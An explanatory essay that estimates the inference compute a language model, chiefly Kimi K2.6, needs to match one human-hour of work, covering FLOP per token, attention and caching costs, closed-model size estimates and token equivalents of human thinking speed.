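# Estimating the inference compute needed to match one human worker

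## What the estimate measures and how the calculation runs

Inference means running an AI model after it has been trained. The computation this takes grows with the size of the model and the length of the text it handles. An estimate of inference compute per human worker measures how much computation a model uses to do the work a competent person would finish in one hour. This unit of work, the human-hour, is based on the person's time, so a memo that takes a person an hour to write counts as one human-hour even if a model writes it in two minutes.

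Most people who want an estimate of the compute needed to match one worker want to divide a supply of computing power by it, to find how many workers that supply could match. The world's stock of AI chips, for example, has passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s (an Nvidia processor that analysts use as a yardstick), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In an essay on “digital workers”, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated how many people's worth of work OpenAI's hardware could do on tasks that AI can already do. Its 90% interval ran from 400,000 workers to around 300 million, which is wide enough that the inputs deserve more attention than the headline figure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models and chips, offers hardware buyers a more practical measure called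 “Agents per Megawatt”, the number of AI agents that a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt of power it draws.

### Tokens, parameters and operations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer set during training. To process a token, the computer turns it into a list of numbers and combines that list with the parameters, layer by layer, until the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

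The running example is Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, lists 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active parameters, the ones a given token passes through. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters sit in 384 blocks and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires, but the other 968 billion still take up memory.

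K2.6 is a convenient example because Moonshot publishes these sizes, whereas outsiders know little about the architecture of closed models. The notes to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* place it at 152 on Epoch's index of model capabilities, close to GPT-5 (August 2025) and 8 points behind GPT-5.5 (April 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. A larger model would need more operations for each token but might need fewer tokens for each task, so a result for K2.6 can't be applied to it directly.

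The calculation counts arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Netlib's *Terms*, a slide from a long-standing repository of numerical software, gives the usual convention, which counts an addition or a multiplication as one operation and a division or a square root as four. Multiplications and additions make up nearly all of a forward pass, so the higher count for divisions and square roots hardly matters here. People who write about AI routinely apply the term "floating-point" to low-precision and even integer arithmetic, and Moonshot distributes K2.6 in a 4-bit integer format.

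FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate. Writers often confuse the two because the abbreviation “FLOPs” can stand for either. The LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes dropping it for this reason, and the discussion below the post includes an example. Someone in an online chat had compared the human brain with the training of GPT-3, giving both figures in “flops”, although the brain figure was a rate and the GPT-3 figure was a total. A commenter pointed out that GPT-3's 10^23 could hardly have been a rate, since it would have been a hundred thousand times the speed of the fastest supercomputer. Read correctly, the figures meant only that training GPT-3 took about as much computation as a brain performs in 100 days.

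### Reading, writing and reusing earlier text

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides each request to a model into two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

Because of that dependence, the model would have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token if the server did not store intermediate results. As the model processes a token, it computes a “key” and a “value” in every layer, lists of numbers that it uses to relate later tokens to this one. The server keeps these lists in memory, in the KV cache. When the model generates its five-hundredth token, it uses the stored keys and values for the preceding tokens and runs a forward pass only for the new one.

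The store can also outlast a single request. An agent loop is software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds back the results of each step, so each request sends nearly the same text as the last, with a little added at the end. If the server has kept the keys and values for the old text, it needs to process only the addition. The reused tokens are called cached tokens, and those not yet processed are called fresh input. Most input tokens in agent work are cached. *InferenceX Research*, from the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes such sessions as having “near-total prefix reuse”, where the prefix is the text already contained in earlier requests. The main drawback of reuse is the memory it takes up. Long conversations fill the chips' fastest memory, as SemiAnalysis explains in its write-up of an agent benchmark, and operators then have to move stored keys and values to slower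 memory.

### The formula

In its short form the estimate is one multiplication:

**FLOP per human-hour = FLOP per token × tokens per human-hour**

The first factor, FLOP per token, depends on the model. A common approximation is twice the number of active parameters, since each one takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For K2.6 that gives 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion FLOP per token, usually written in the literature as 6.4e10, where e10 means "times ten to the tenth power".

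The second factor belongs to the work, and it is much harder to pin down. Epoch AI gets a first value from the speed of human thought, which it converts to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. The simplest case then runs:

6.4e10 FLOP per token × 30,000 tokens per human-hour = 1.92e15 FLOP per human-hour

So K2.6 would need roughly 2e15 operations for an hour of human work and about 1.5e16 for an eight-hour day. This assumes that one token from the model is equivalent to one token of human thought, an assumption Epoch itself avoids relying on.

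The short form treats every token alike and supposes that the model succeeds every time. A fuller form drops both simplifications:

**FLOP per human-hour = (F_out × T_out + F_fresh × T_fresh + F_cached × T_cached) ÷ s**

Each T is the number of tokens of one kind (output, fresh input or cached input) that the model processes in a single attempt at an hour's worth of work. Each F is the FLOP per token for that kind, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model generates before it answers, whether or not the user sees them.

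For output and fresh input, F is close to twice the active parameters. For cached input it is close to zero, because the model runs no new forward pass on those tokens. Later tokens still attend to them, but F_out and F_fresh include that work, so both rise as the text gets longer. The calculation has a separate term for cached input because usage figures often count cached tokens together with all the others, and multiplying such a total by 6.4e10 would badly overstate the computation.

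The compute estimate depends heavily on which tokens are counted. To convert a software engineer's daily spending allowance into tokens, Epoch AI assumed 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, with 80% of the input billed at the cached price. For one such request to K2.6, counting all 26,000 tokens at the full rate gives 1.7e15 FLOP. Excluding the 20,000 cached tokens gives 3.8e14, less than a quarter as much. Counting only the output, as estimates based on writing speed tend to do, gives 6.4e13, or 1/26 of the highest figure. Only the second figure roughly matches the arithmetic that the chips perform.

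Dividing by s accounts for failed attempts. Moonshot reports that K2.6 solved 80.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, averaged over ten runs. With s at 0.802, each success takes the computation of about 1.25 attempts, and the simplest case rises from 1.9e15 to 2.4e15 FLOP. The correction is small here, but the same average score could arise in two ways. Each attempt at each problem may have an 80% chance of success, in which case someone can retry until all the work is done. Or the model may fail on the same fifth of the problems every time. If the user gives up on those after one attempt, the computation per finished problem is again about 1.25 attempts, but a fifth of the work remains undone, and further retries would only add computation. Both readings also assume that telling a failure from a success takes no effort, which is reasonable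 for code with automatic tests but much less so for a legal memo.

### From an hour of work to a number of workers

A human-equivalent worker is AI capacity that completes eight human-hours of work a day, the same as one person working an eight-hour day. The definition covers output on tasks the model can do, not whether the model could hold down a job. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, and none met its standard for employees, according to the summary of a November 2026 report on its *Publications* page. An estimate of a million workers therefore means a million people's worth of hours on whatever subset of tasks the models can finish.

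With the definition in place, it helps to keep apart three quantities that discussions of AI workers often run together.

FLOP per human-hour is a total that stays the same however fast the model runs, while FLOP/s while working is a rate that rises with the model's speed. If K2.6 spreads its 30,000 tokens over a full hour, at a human pace, it averages 5.3e11 FLOP/s. If it instead generates 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept, it finishes in a little over 14 minutes and averages 2.2e12 FLOP/s, but the total is still 1.92e15 FLOP. Multiplying the higher rate by a full hour would therefore overstate the compute needed for one human-hour of work by a factor of about four.

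The number of workers that a fleet of chips supports follows from the amount, with no need to settle the speed:

**workers = useful FLOP that the fleet performs in a day ÷ (8 × FLOP per human-hour)**

A machine that delivers a useful 1e15 FLOP/s around the clock performs 8.6e19 FLOP a day. In the simplest case, matching one worker takes 1.5e16 FLOP a day, so the machine supports about 5,600 workers. If each copy of the model runs at 35 tokens a second, the machine runs about 450 copies. Each copy does 4.2 human-hours of work an hour around the clock, which equals the output of 12.6 people working eight-hour days. Measures like Agents per Megawatt count copies, while the headcounts in forecasts usually count workers. At this speed, the two differ by more than a factor of ten even when the underlying facts are the same. Epoch's essay acknowledges only in a footnote that it glosses over how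 fast the systems run.

The estimate of 5,600 workers from one such machine is provisional because every input behind it is. The figure of 6.4e10 FLOP per token omits the compute used to relate each token to the text before it, which is minor in a short exchange but can be large in a long one. The figure of 30,000 tokens an hour is based on a person thinking, so it excludes the extra tokens a model uses when it reasons at length before each step or reads new documents and tool results. Epoch AI got a higher count when it looked at how many tokens GPT-5 used on tasks with known human times. The token count affects the result more than any other input. The success rate, which the simplest case sets at 100%, varies with the model and the task. The machine's “useful” 1e15 FLOP/s is also uncertain, since chips deliver only a fraction of their advertised peak, partly because they wait for data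 from memory during decode. That shortfall directly reduces the number of workers but doesn't change the FLOP per human-hour.

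## Counting the operations needed for one token

The figure of 6.4e10 FLOP per token for Kimi K2.6 includes only the arithmetic involving the model's weights. In long texts, relating each token to the earlier ones can make the true count more than ten times higher.

### Two operations per weight

Nearly all of a model's parameters are entries in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In each layer, the chip multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token by several of these matrices. To get one number of the result, it multiplies each entry in a row of the matrix by the matching number in the token's list and adds the product to a running total. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A matrix with 3 rows of 4 entries has 12 parameters and takes 24 operations. The true count is 21, because the first product in each row needs no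 addition, but the difference is negligible when rows have thousands of entries.

For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They counted 2N operations plus a term that grows with the length of the text, and left out minor operations such as normalisation.

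They also left the embedding table out of N. The table holds a starting list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and looking up a token means copying one row, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the end of the model, though, the chip multiplies the final list by a matrix the same size as the table to score every possible next token, and this takes two operations per weight, as with any other matrix. The vocabulary can make up a large share of a small model's parameters, and according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), ignoring those parameters biases estimates for such models.

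K2.6's configuration file, in a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the dimensions of every part, so anyone can add up the weights used to process one token. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token on its own, contribute 24.2 billion weights, the attention matrices 6.2 billion, the output matrix 1.2 billion and some small routing matrices 0.2 billion. The total is 31.7 billion, or 32.9 billion with the input table included. Including the table makes little difference, since doubling either total gives a figure within 3% of 6.4e10.

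### Why only the active parameters count

K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token skips most of the weights, whereas in a dense model every token passes through all of them. In 60 of the 61 layers, the feed-forward part consists of 384 blocks, called experts, plus a shared expert. A small matrix in each of these layers, the router, scores the 384 experts for each token and selects the top eight. The layer then adds up the outputs, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher.

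Each expert has about 44 million weights. The nine experts that a token uses have 396 million weights per layer, out of 17 billion for all 385. The others must stay in memory only because the next token may use them. Doubling K2.6's total of one trillion parameters would give 2e12 FLOP per token, which is about 31 times too many.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi, compares a dense model with 32 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with about a seventh as many active parameters, both trained on the same data. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. The developers were testing their own models, but if the results are even roughly right, two models of similar ability can differ sevenfold in FLOP per token. The dense model also needs the same 6.4e10 FLOP per token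 for its weights as K2.6, which has thirty times as many parameters in total. So neither a model's ability nor its total number of parameters is a good guide to this part of the estimate.

### Relating a token to the text before it

The rest of the arithmetic comes from attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens. The server has stored two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, and the new token gets another list, called a query. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. For every earlier token, a head multiplies the query by the key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to measure the token's relevance. It then multiplies the token's value by that measure and adds the result to a running sum.

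Both steps again take one multiplication and one addition per entry, which gives the formula that Epoch AI uses:

**attention FLOP per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers**

Here d_k is the number of entries in one head's key (the query has the same number), and d_v is the number in its value. The context length is the number of tokens the new token attends to, "heads" is the number of heads in each layer, and "layers" is the number of layers in the model.

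In K2.6, a key has 192 entries, of which 128 carry content and 64 carry the token's position. A value has 128. With 64 heads and 61 layers, each earlier token costs 2 × 320 × 64 × 61, or about 2.5 million FLOP. That is tiny next to 64 billion, but it adds up. At 8,000 tokens of context, attention takes 2.0e10 FLOP, about a third of the weight term. At 25,000 it takes 6.2e10, and at 128,000 it takes 3.2e11, five times the weight term. The two are equal at about 25,600 tokens. (For simplicity, Epoch leaves out the 64 position entries, which would move that point to about 32,000.)

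These figures apply to a token at the end of a text of that length. When the model reads a long prompt from scratch, the average token looks back over only half of it, because each token sees only the text before it. Averaged over the whole prompt, attention doesn't take as many operations as the weights until the prompt reaches about 51,000 tokens. In an agent loop, the server has usually stored most of the text already and the new tokens come at the end, so the figures for the full length apply.

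Kaplan and colleagues were right to drop the attention term from their own estimates, because they worked mostly with 1,024 tokens of context. By their formula, the attention term in the standard design of the time equals 2N only when the context is 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). K2.6 has a width of 7,168, so that rule of thumb would put the crossover at 86,000 tokens. The true average figure is lower, mainly because K2.6's attention heads are large for its width.

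Larger models can process longer texts before this happens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that, if a model keeps its proportions as it grows, the ratio of attention operations to weight operations falls with the cube root of the parameter count. A model with eight times the parameters could therefore process twice the context at the same ratio.

### Why compressed attention costs more during decode

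K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. An ordinary design of the same shape would store 20,480 numbers for each token in each layer. K2.6 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 for position, which is about one thirty-sixth as many.

During prefill, the server expands each compressed list into full keys and values once, and all the tokens it reads in parallel use the result. During decode, it would have to expand the whole store again for every new token. Expanding the list for one earlier token takes about 1e9 FLOP across all layers, roughly 400 times as much as attending to that token.

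Servers avoid this by rearranging the algebra. They transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed list, which gives the same number as comparing the original query with an expanded key. The transformation takes no more operations than expanding a single token, however long the text is. But each comparison now runs over 576 entries instead of 192, and the sum of values runs over 512 instead of 128. The total rises from 320 to 1,088, so attention takes 3.4 times as many operations. Epoch AI says roughly four times in its main text but corrects this to about three in a note, because the position entries stay the same size.

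The trade makes sense for operators because chips mostly wait for data from memory during decode and have unused arithmetic capacity. But it lowers the crossover in the FLOP count from 25,600 tokens to about 7,500.

| Context length | Reading: attention | Reading: total | Generating: attention | Generating: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.0e10 | 8.4e10 | 6.8e10 | 1.3e11 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6.2e10 | 1.3e11 | 2.1e11 | 2.8e11 |
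| 128,000 tokens | 3.2e11 | 3.8e11 | 1.1e12 | 1.2e12 |

The table gives K2.6's FLOP per token at the end of each context. In the last row, generating one token takes 18 times the 2N figure.

Including attention raises the earlier estimates. The request with 20,000 cached tokens, 5,000 fresh ones and 1,000 tokens of output takes 8.8e14 FLOP, compared with 3.8e14 under the 2N rule. This is still only about half the total from counting all 26,000 tokens at the full 2N rate. The simplest case, in which K2.6 generates 30,000 tokens for an hour of work, changes even more. If it generated them in one unbroken stretch, the average token would attend to 15,000 others, and the hour of work would take 5.7e15 FLOP instead of 1.9e15. Splitting the work into short, separate requests would bring the figure back down towards 1.9e15.

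The formula assumes that each token attends to everything before it. In some newer models, a token attends only to a selection of the earlier text, so the formula gives an upper limit on the number of operations.

### Speculative decoding and lower precision

Operators also use two techniques that make a model faster or cheaper to run, and they affect a FLOP count quite differently.

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one forward pass and keeps those before the first mistake. The main model also processes the guesses it discards, so it performs more arithmetic per finished token, even though the text appears sooner.

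NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6-Eagle3*, a draft model made for K2.6, guesses three tokens at a time. NVIDIA reports an average acceptance length of 2.62 on one benchmark and 2.67 on another. Acceptance length usually includes the one token that the main model supplies itself in each round. If NVIDIA uses that definition, K2.6 processes four tokens (the last confirmed one and three guesses) to gain about 2.65, so each finished token takes roughly 1.5 times as much arithmetic as it would without drafting. The draft model's files take up 3.68 GB, which at 16 bits per weight means at most 1.8 billion parameters, and running it three times per round adds at most 7% of K2.6's weight term.

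An estimate can include the compute used on guesses rejected in speculative decoding either by adding 50% to the FLOP per output token or by treating it as wasted work later, when operations are converted into chips. Doing both would count it twice. Speculative decoding doesn't affect prefill or change the number of tokens in the finished text.

Lower numerical precision doesn't change the number of operations. In Moonshot's release, the experts chosen by the router have 4-bit weights, while the attention matrices, the shared experts and the output matrix keep 16 bits. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) is another version that uses NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. In either version, processing a token still involves 32 billion weights, with one multiplication and one addition for each.

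Precision changes how much memory the weights take up and how fast a chip performs operations. Epoch AI therefore divides the weight operations by the chips' 4-bit speed and the attention operations by their 8-bit speed, so equal FLOP counts in the two parts take different amounts of time. Lower precision may also make a model slightly less accurate, but any such loss belongs in the success rate or the number of tokens per task, not in the operations per token.

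### Guessing the size of closed models

Outsiders have to infer the number of active parameters in a closed model. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, or 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token by the 2N rule. Epoch gives the range in a footnote without deriving it.

Epoch's other figures allow a rough check. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's hardware could perform about 1e25 FLOP a day for inference. It also estimated, from the number of messages sent, that GPT-5 generated around 20 trillion tokens a day. If all that computation went into those tokens, each would take 5e11 FLOP, which corresponds to 250 billion active parameters. That is probably too high, because the same hardware also processes prompts, attends to long contexts and runs other models. But the 1e25 figure depends on OpenAI's chip utilization, which Epoch puts anywhere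 from 5% to 30%. The check makes Epoch's range look reasonable but doesn't narrow it much.

Price is the most useful public clue to the size of newer models. When Epoch AI compared prices in May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch guessed that OpenAI kept half its price as gross margin and that Moonshot sold close to cost. It concluded that GPT-5.5 was significantly larger than K2.6, and that GPT-5.4 mini, which sold for about the same price as K2.6, was probably smaller.

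Epoch didn't give a size for GPT-5.5, but its assumptions imply one. Half of GPT-5.5's $30 is $15, which is 3.75 times K2.6's $4. If cost per token is proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 has about 120 billion active parameters and needs 2.4e11 FLOP per token. The same reasoning gives about 16 billion active parameters for GPT-5.4 mini.

The margin is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. An 80% margin would imply that GPT-5.5 has 48 billion active parameters, and a 20% margin would imply 192 billion. The assumption that cost is proportional to active parameters is also doubtful. A model with many inactive experts takes up more memory than its active parameters suggest, and a company with many customers can share each chip among more users, which lowers its cost per token. Companies can also charge more for a model because it is better than its rivals.

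A model's speed depends more on how the company chooses to run it than on its size. A larger model should take longer over each token, but an operator can speed it up by spreading it over more chips, serving fewer users at once or using speculative decoding. In Epoch's spot checks, K2.6 ran at around 35 tokens a second, GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. If speed depended only on size, GPT-5.5 would be about the size of K2.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, would be a good deal smaller, which contradicts the evidence from prices. Price is also a poor guide to size, but it is better than speed because a company can't sell below cost indefinitely.

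### The trouble with working back from training compute

A third method starts from the computation used for training, which outsiders can sometimes estimate from a developer's chips and the length of the training run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. The forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes about twice that.

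The total training compute isn't enough to find N, because D is also unknown. People often estimate D using DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, whose result they usually summarise as 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the formula gives a training compute of 120N², so N = √(training compute / 120).

Open models show how badly this can go wrong. K2.5 is a natural test because it has the same architecture as K2.6. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), later extended to cover models from 2026, puts the training data of Kimi K2.5 at about 15 trillion tokens, though the survey is a weak source. Developers' reports cover two Korean models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and about 8.5 trillion training tokens, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 15 billion and 10 trillion.

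| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Size inferred from the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 470 | 155 billion |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 260 | 118 billion |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 670 | 87 billion |

The method overstates both the active parameters and the FLOP per token by a factor of 3.6 to 5.8. Its estimates don't match the models' total parameters either, which are about 1 trillion, 688 billion and 250 billion.

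*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that "compute optimal" in Chinchilla's result means the mix of parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss (prediction error) for a fixed training budget. This doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, so a developer who expects to generate trillions of tokens can save a great deal of compute by training a smaller model for longer than that optimum. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers usually did something similar, although they attributed it to hardware constraints. The Chinchilla ratio also comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

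Suppose a closed model took 1e25 FLOP to train. It would have about 290 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, but only 50 to 80 billion active parameters at the ratios of the three open models. Nobody outside the company knows which ratio it used, so the model's size would be uncertain by a factor of about six even if we knew its training compute exactly.

### FLOP per token for four models

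DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese model, has almost the same architecture as K2.6. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. The default settings in K2.6's code, which describe a model like DeepSeek-V3, specify 128 attention heads per layer, while K2.6 has 64. The two models' weight terms differ by only 16%, but DeepSeek-V3's attention term is twice as large. At 25,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3 needs almost twice as many operations as K2.6 to generate a token.

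The table leaves out speculative decoding. The third column gives the 2N figure, and the fourth adds the attention operations for a token generated at 25,000 tokens of context.

| Model | Active parameters | Weights only | With attention | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion, published | 6.4e10 | 2.8e11 | About 3% on the weights; attention depends on context length and on how the operator runs the model |
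| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion, published | 7.4e10 | 5.0e11 | As for K2.6, with attention a larger share |
| GPT-5 | 50 to 300 billion, estimated by Epoch AI | 1e11 to 6e11 | Unknown | A factor of six on the weights alone |
| GPT-5.5 | About 120 billion, inferred from price | 2.4e11 | Unknown | 1e11 to 4e11 for margins between 80% and 20%; wider if cost doesn't follow active parameters |

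## Expressing human thinking speed in tokens

The figure of 30,000 tokens per human-hour in the simplest case is a thinking-speed anchor. It is based on how fast people think, read, speak or write, not on how many tokens a model used for the same work. Several writers have proposed such anchors, most of them between 4,000 and 36,000 tokens per hour. For Kimi K2.6, at 6.4e10 FLOP per token, that range is equivalent to 2.6e14 to 2.3e15 FLOP per human-hour.

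At three quarters of a word per token, one word a minute comes to 80 tokens an hour (60 ÷ 0.75). Deciding which words to count is much harder than converting them to tokens.

### Where the published figures come from

Typing is the easiest to measure. A common average is 52 words a minute, or about 4,200 tokens an hour. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection* gives an average of 51 words a minute, with a small fraction of people reaching 120 or more. But people taking typing tests usually copy a text, and someone who has to work out what to write produces fewer words in an hour. The average typing speed is therefore higher than the rate at which a worker produces text, though it is probably lower than the rate at which they think.

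People read faster than they type, at about 238 words a minute on average, or 19,000 tokens an hour. Estimates based on eye movements are higher. Zheng and Meister (2024) write in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a reader's eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, or 28 to 45 letters a second. At five letters a word, that would be roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. But they also write that a speed reader can triple the usual rate and reach 700 words a minute, which implies a usual rate of about 230, so 238 words a minute looks like the safer figure.

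Epoch AI considered counting the words people speak or write, but decided that this would probably give too low a number because people think far more than they speak or write. It instead used 380 words a minute as the speed of thought, which gives its estimate of 240,000 tokens a day. It doesn't explain in its essay who measured that speed, on whom or how. The figure is 60% above the average reading speed and more than twice the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister cite as the recommended pace for narrators. It may be a reasonable guess, but without a supporting measurement it should be treated as an assumption.

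Two other well-known estimates are explicitly assumptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a person's internal monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute. That is 75 words a minute, about half the speed of narration. At that pace, a person would need a 40-hour week to produce the 240,000 tokens that Epoch assigns to a single day. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens a second, a deliberately generous allowance for everything one person writes, says and thinks. He has also given the figure as 10 words a second, which would be a third more tokens.

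McNamara and Marpu (2025) write in *Exponential Shift*, a paper on AI and the labour market, that people can process 5,000 to 20,000 tokens an hour. Their estimates for particular jobs are much lower, from 1,200 tokens an hour in customer service to 3,000 for software developers and AI researchers, because these cover only the text the job involves. McNamara and Marpu call the job estimates approximations inspired by productivity research, so the figure of 1,315 tokens an hour for an administrative assistant is more precise than the method can support.

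| Anchor | Original figure | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text handled at work, by job | 1,200 to 3,000 tokens an hour | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1,200 to 3,000 | Rough approximation |
| Typing | 52 words a minute | 1.2 | 4,200 | Measured average |
| Aschenbrenner's internal monologue | 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 6,000 | Assumption |
| Narration | 160 words a minute | 3.6 | 12,800 | Recommended pace for listeners |
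| Reading | 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 19,000 | Measured average |
| Speed of thought | 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 30,400 | Stated without a method |
| Davidson's total for one person | 10 tokens a second | 10 | 36,000 | Deliberately generous assumption |

The measured averages in the table are for typing and reading, not thinking. The figures for thinking speed are all guesses.

Adding the rows together wouldn't solve this, because reading, typing and inner speech overlap and the sum would count some activity twice. Many people hear the words in their heads as they read, and people who are typing are usually also thinking about the sentence. The mix of activities in a typical hour also depends on the job. Half an hour of reading and half an hour of typing comes to about 11,600 tokens at the average speeds, about four fifths of them input.

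### The speed of inner speech

If people thought in a steady stream of words, the speed of that stream would be the right basis for the estimate. Research on inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people report, supports figures both far below and far above Epoch's.

To measure how often inner speech occurs, researchers give participants a beeper that goes off at random. Fernyhough (2026) explains in *Inner Speech* that participants learn to describe what they were experiencing just before it sounded. In interviews, researchers then separate inner speaking from mental images, feelings and thoughts that seem to come without words or pictures. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, an online essay, reports that inner speaking appears in about 20 to 23% of the sampled moments. The magazine Dazed gives 26% for research by Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada,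 Las Vegas.

The essay multiplies the 23% by a speed of about 260 words a minute, taken from an experiment that timed inner speech in syllables. Over 16 waking hours, this comes to 57,000 words, or 76,000 tokens. That is about 4,800 tokens an hour, which is less than a sixth of Epoch's figure but close to Aschenbrenner's 6,000. His figure corresponds to an inner voice that runs at 260 words a minute for 29% of the time.

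The low average comes from beeps throughout the day, including while people cook, commute and daydream. They may talk to themselves a good deal more during work such as drafting a contract. But even an inner voice that never paused would produce only 20,800 tokens an hour at 260 words a minute, a third less than Epoch assumes.

A much higher estimate requires counting words that people don't fully say, even silently. Fernyhough explains that inner speech is often condensed, so that a fragment stands for a whole sentence. Someone at the front door who thinks "keys" may mean "I left my keys at the office and will have to go back for them". In a 1990 experiment, people solved verbal problems in silence while the researcher recorded the faint activity of their speech muscles. They reported the condensed inner speech they had used for each problem, then expanded it into a full account of how they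 had solved it. The expanded accounts were equivalent to speech at more than 4,000 words a minute.

That is 320,000 tokens an hour, more than ten times Epoch's figure, and for K2.6 it would mean 2e16 FLOP per human-hour. Counting this way has some merit, because a language model that reasons in full sentences has to write out what a person leaves implicit. But the participants composed the accounts after solving the problems. People who explain a solution afterwards tend to tidy it up and supply reasons, so some of the words may not correspond to anything that happened at the time. Applying the rate from a burst of problem-solving to a whole working hour is also a large extrapolation.

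The experiments on inner speech therefore support estimates from about 5,000 to 320,000 tokens an hour. Most of that gap depends on whether one counts the words that pass through a person's head or the words needed to write the thought down.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measure human speed in bits rather than words. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can pick out one item from about a million, which is why a good player can win Twenty Questions. To find a person's rate, they estimate how many different actions the person could have taken in a given time and how likely each was, then calculate how many bits it takes to specify the one that occurred.

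Their main example is a fast typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the calculation is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Other activities give similar results. Zheng and Meister estimate about 5 bits a second for people who press a button to match a light and 7 for top Tetris players. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, at nearly 12 bits a second. The estimates are higher for reading (28 to 45 bits a second) and for speech (39, from a study of 17 languages), though Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure still includes some redundancy. They consider many of their estimates reliable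 to within a factor of two.

There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so a person who works at 10 bits a second gets through 36,000 bits, and

**tokens per human-hour = 36,000 ÷ bits per token**

The answer depends entirely on the number of bits in a token, and there are several ways to choose it.

| How to value a token | Bits per token | Tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal choice among K2.6's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens | 17.3 | 2,100 |
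| Equal choice among 1,024 tokens | 10 | 3,600 |
| Ordinary English at one bit per character | 3.75 | 9,600 |
| Highly predictable text | 1 | 36,000 |

The second row follows *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a blog post that equates 10 bits a second with one token a second for a vocabulary of 1,024. The arithmetic is right, but both this row and the first are calculated as if every token were equally likely at every point. After "the United States of", nearly all the probability falls on one word, which therefore carries hardly any information. Zheng and Meister reject the same shortcut for typing, because counting the keys on the keyboard would greatly overstate the information in a keystroke.

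For English text, the third row is the best of the four. A token of three quarters of a word has about 3.75 characters, and so about 3.75 bits at about one bit per character. The exact number of bits per character is still uncertain. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* gives 1.08 as the lowest estimate from language models at the time, and notes that such estimates reflect the quality of the model as well as the language. Using 1.08 lowers the result only slightly, to 8,900 tokens an hour.

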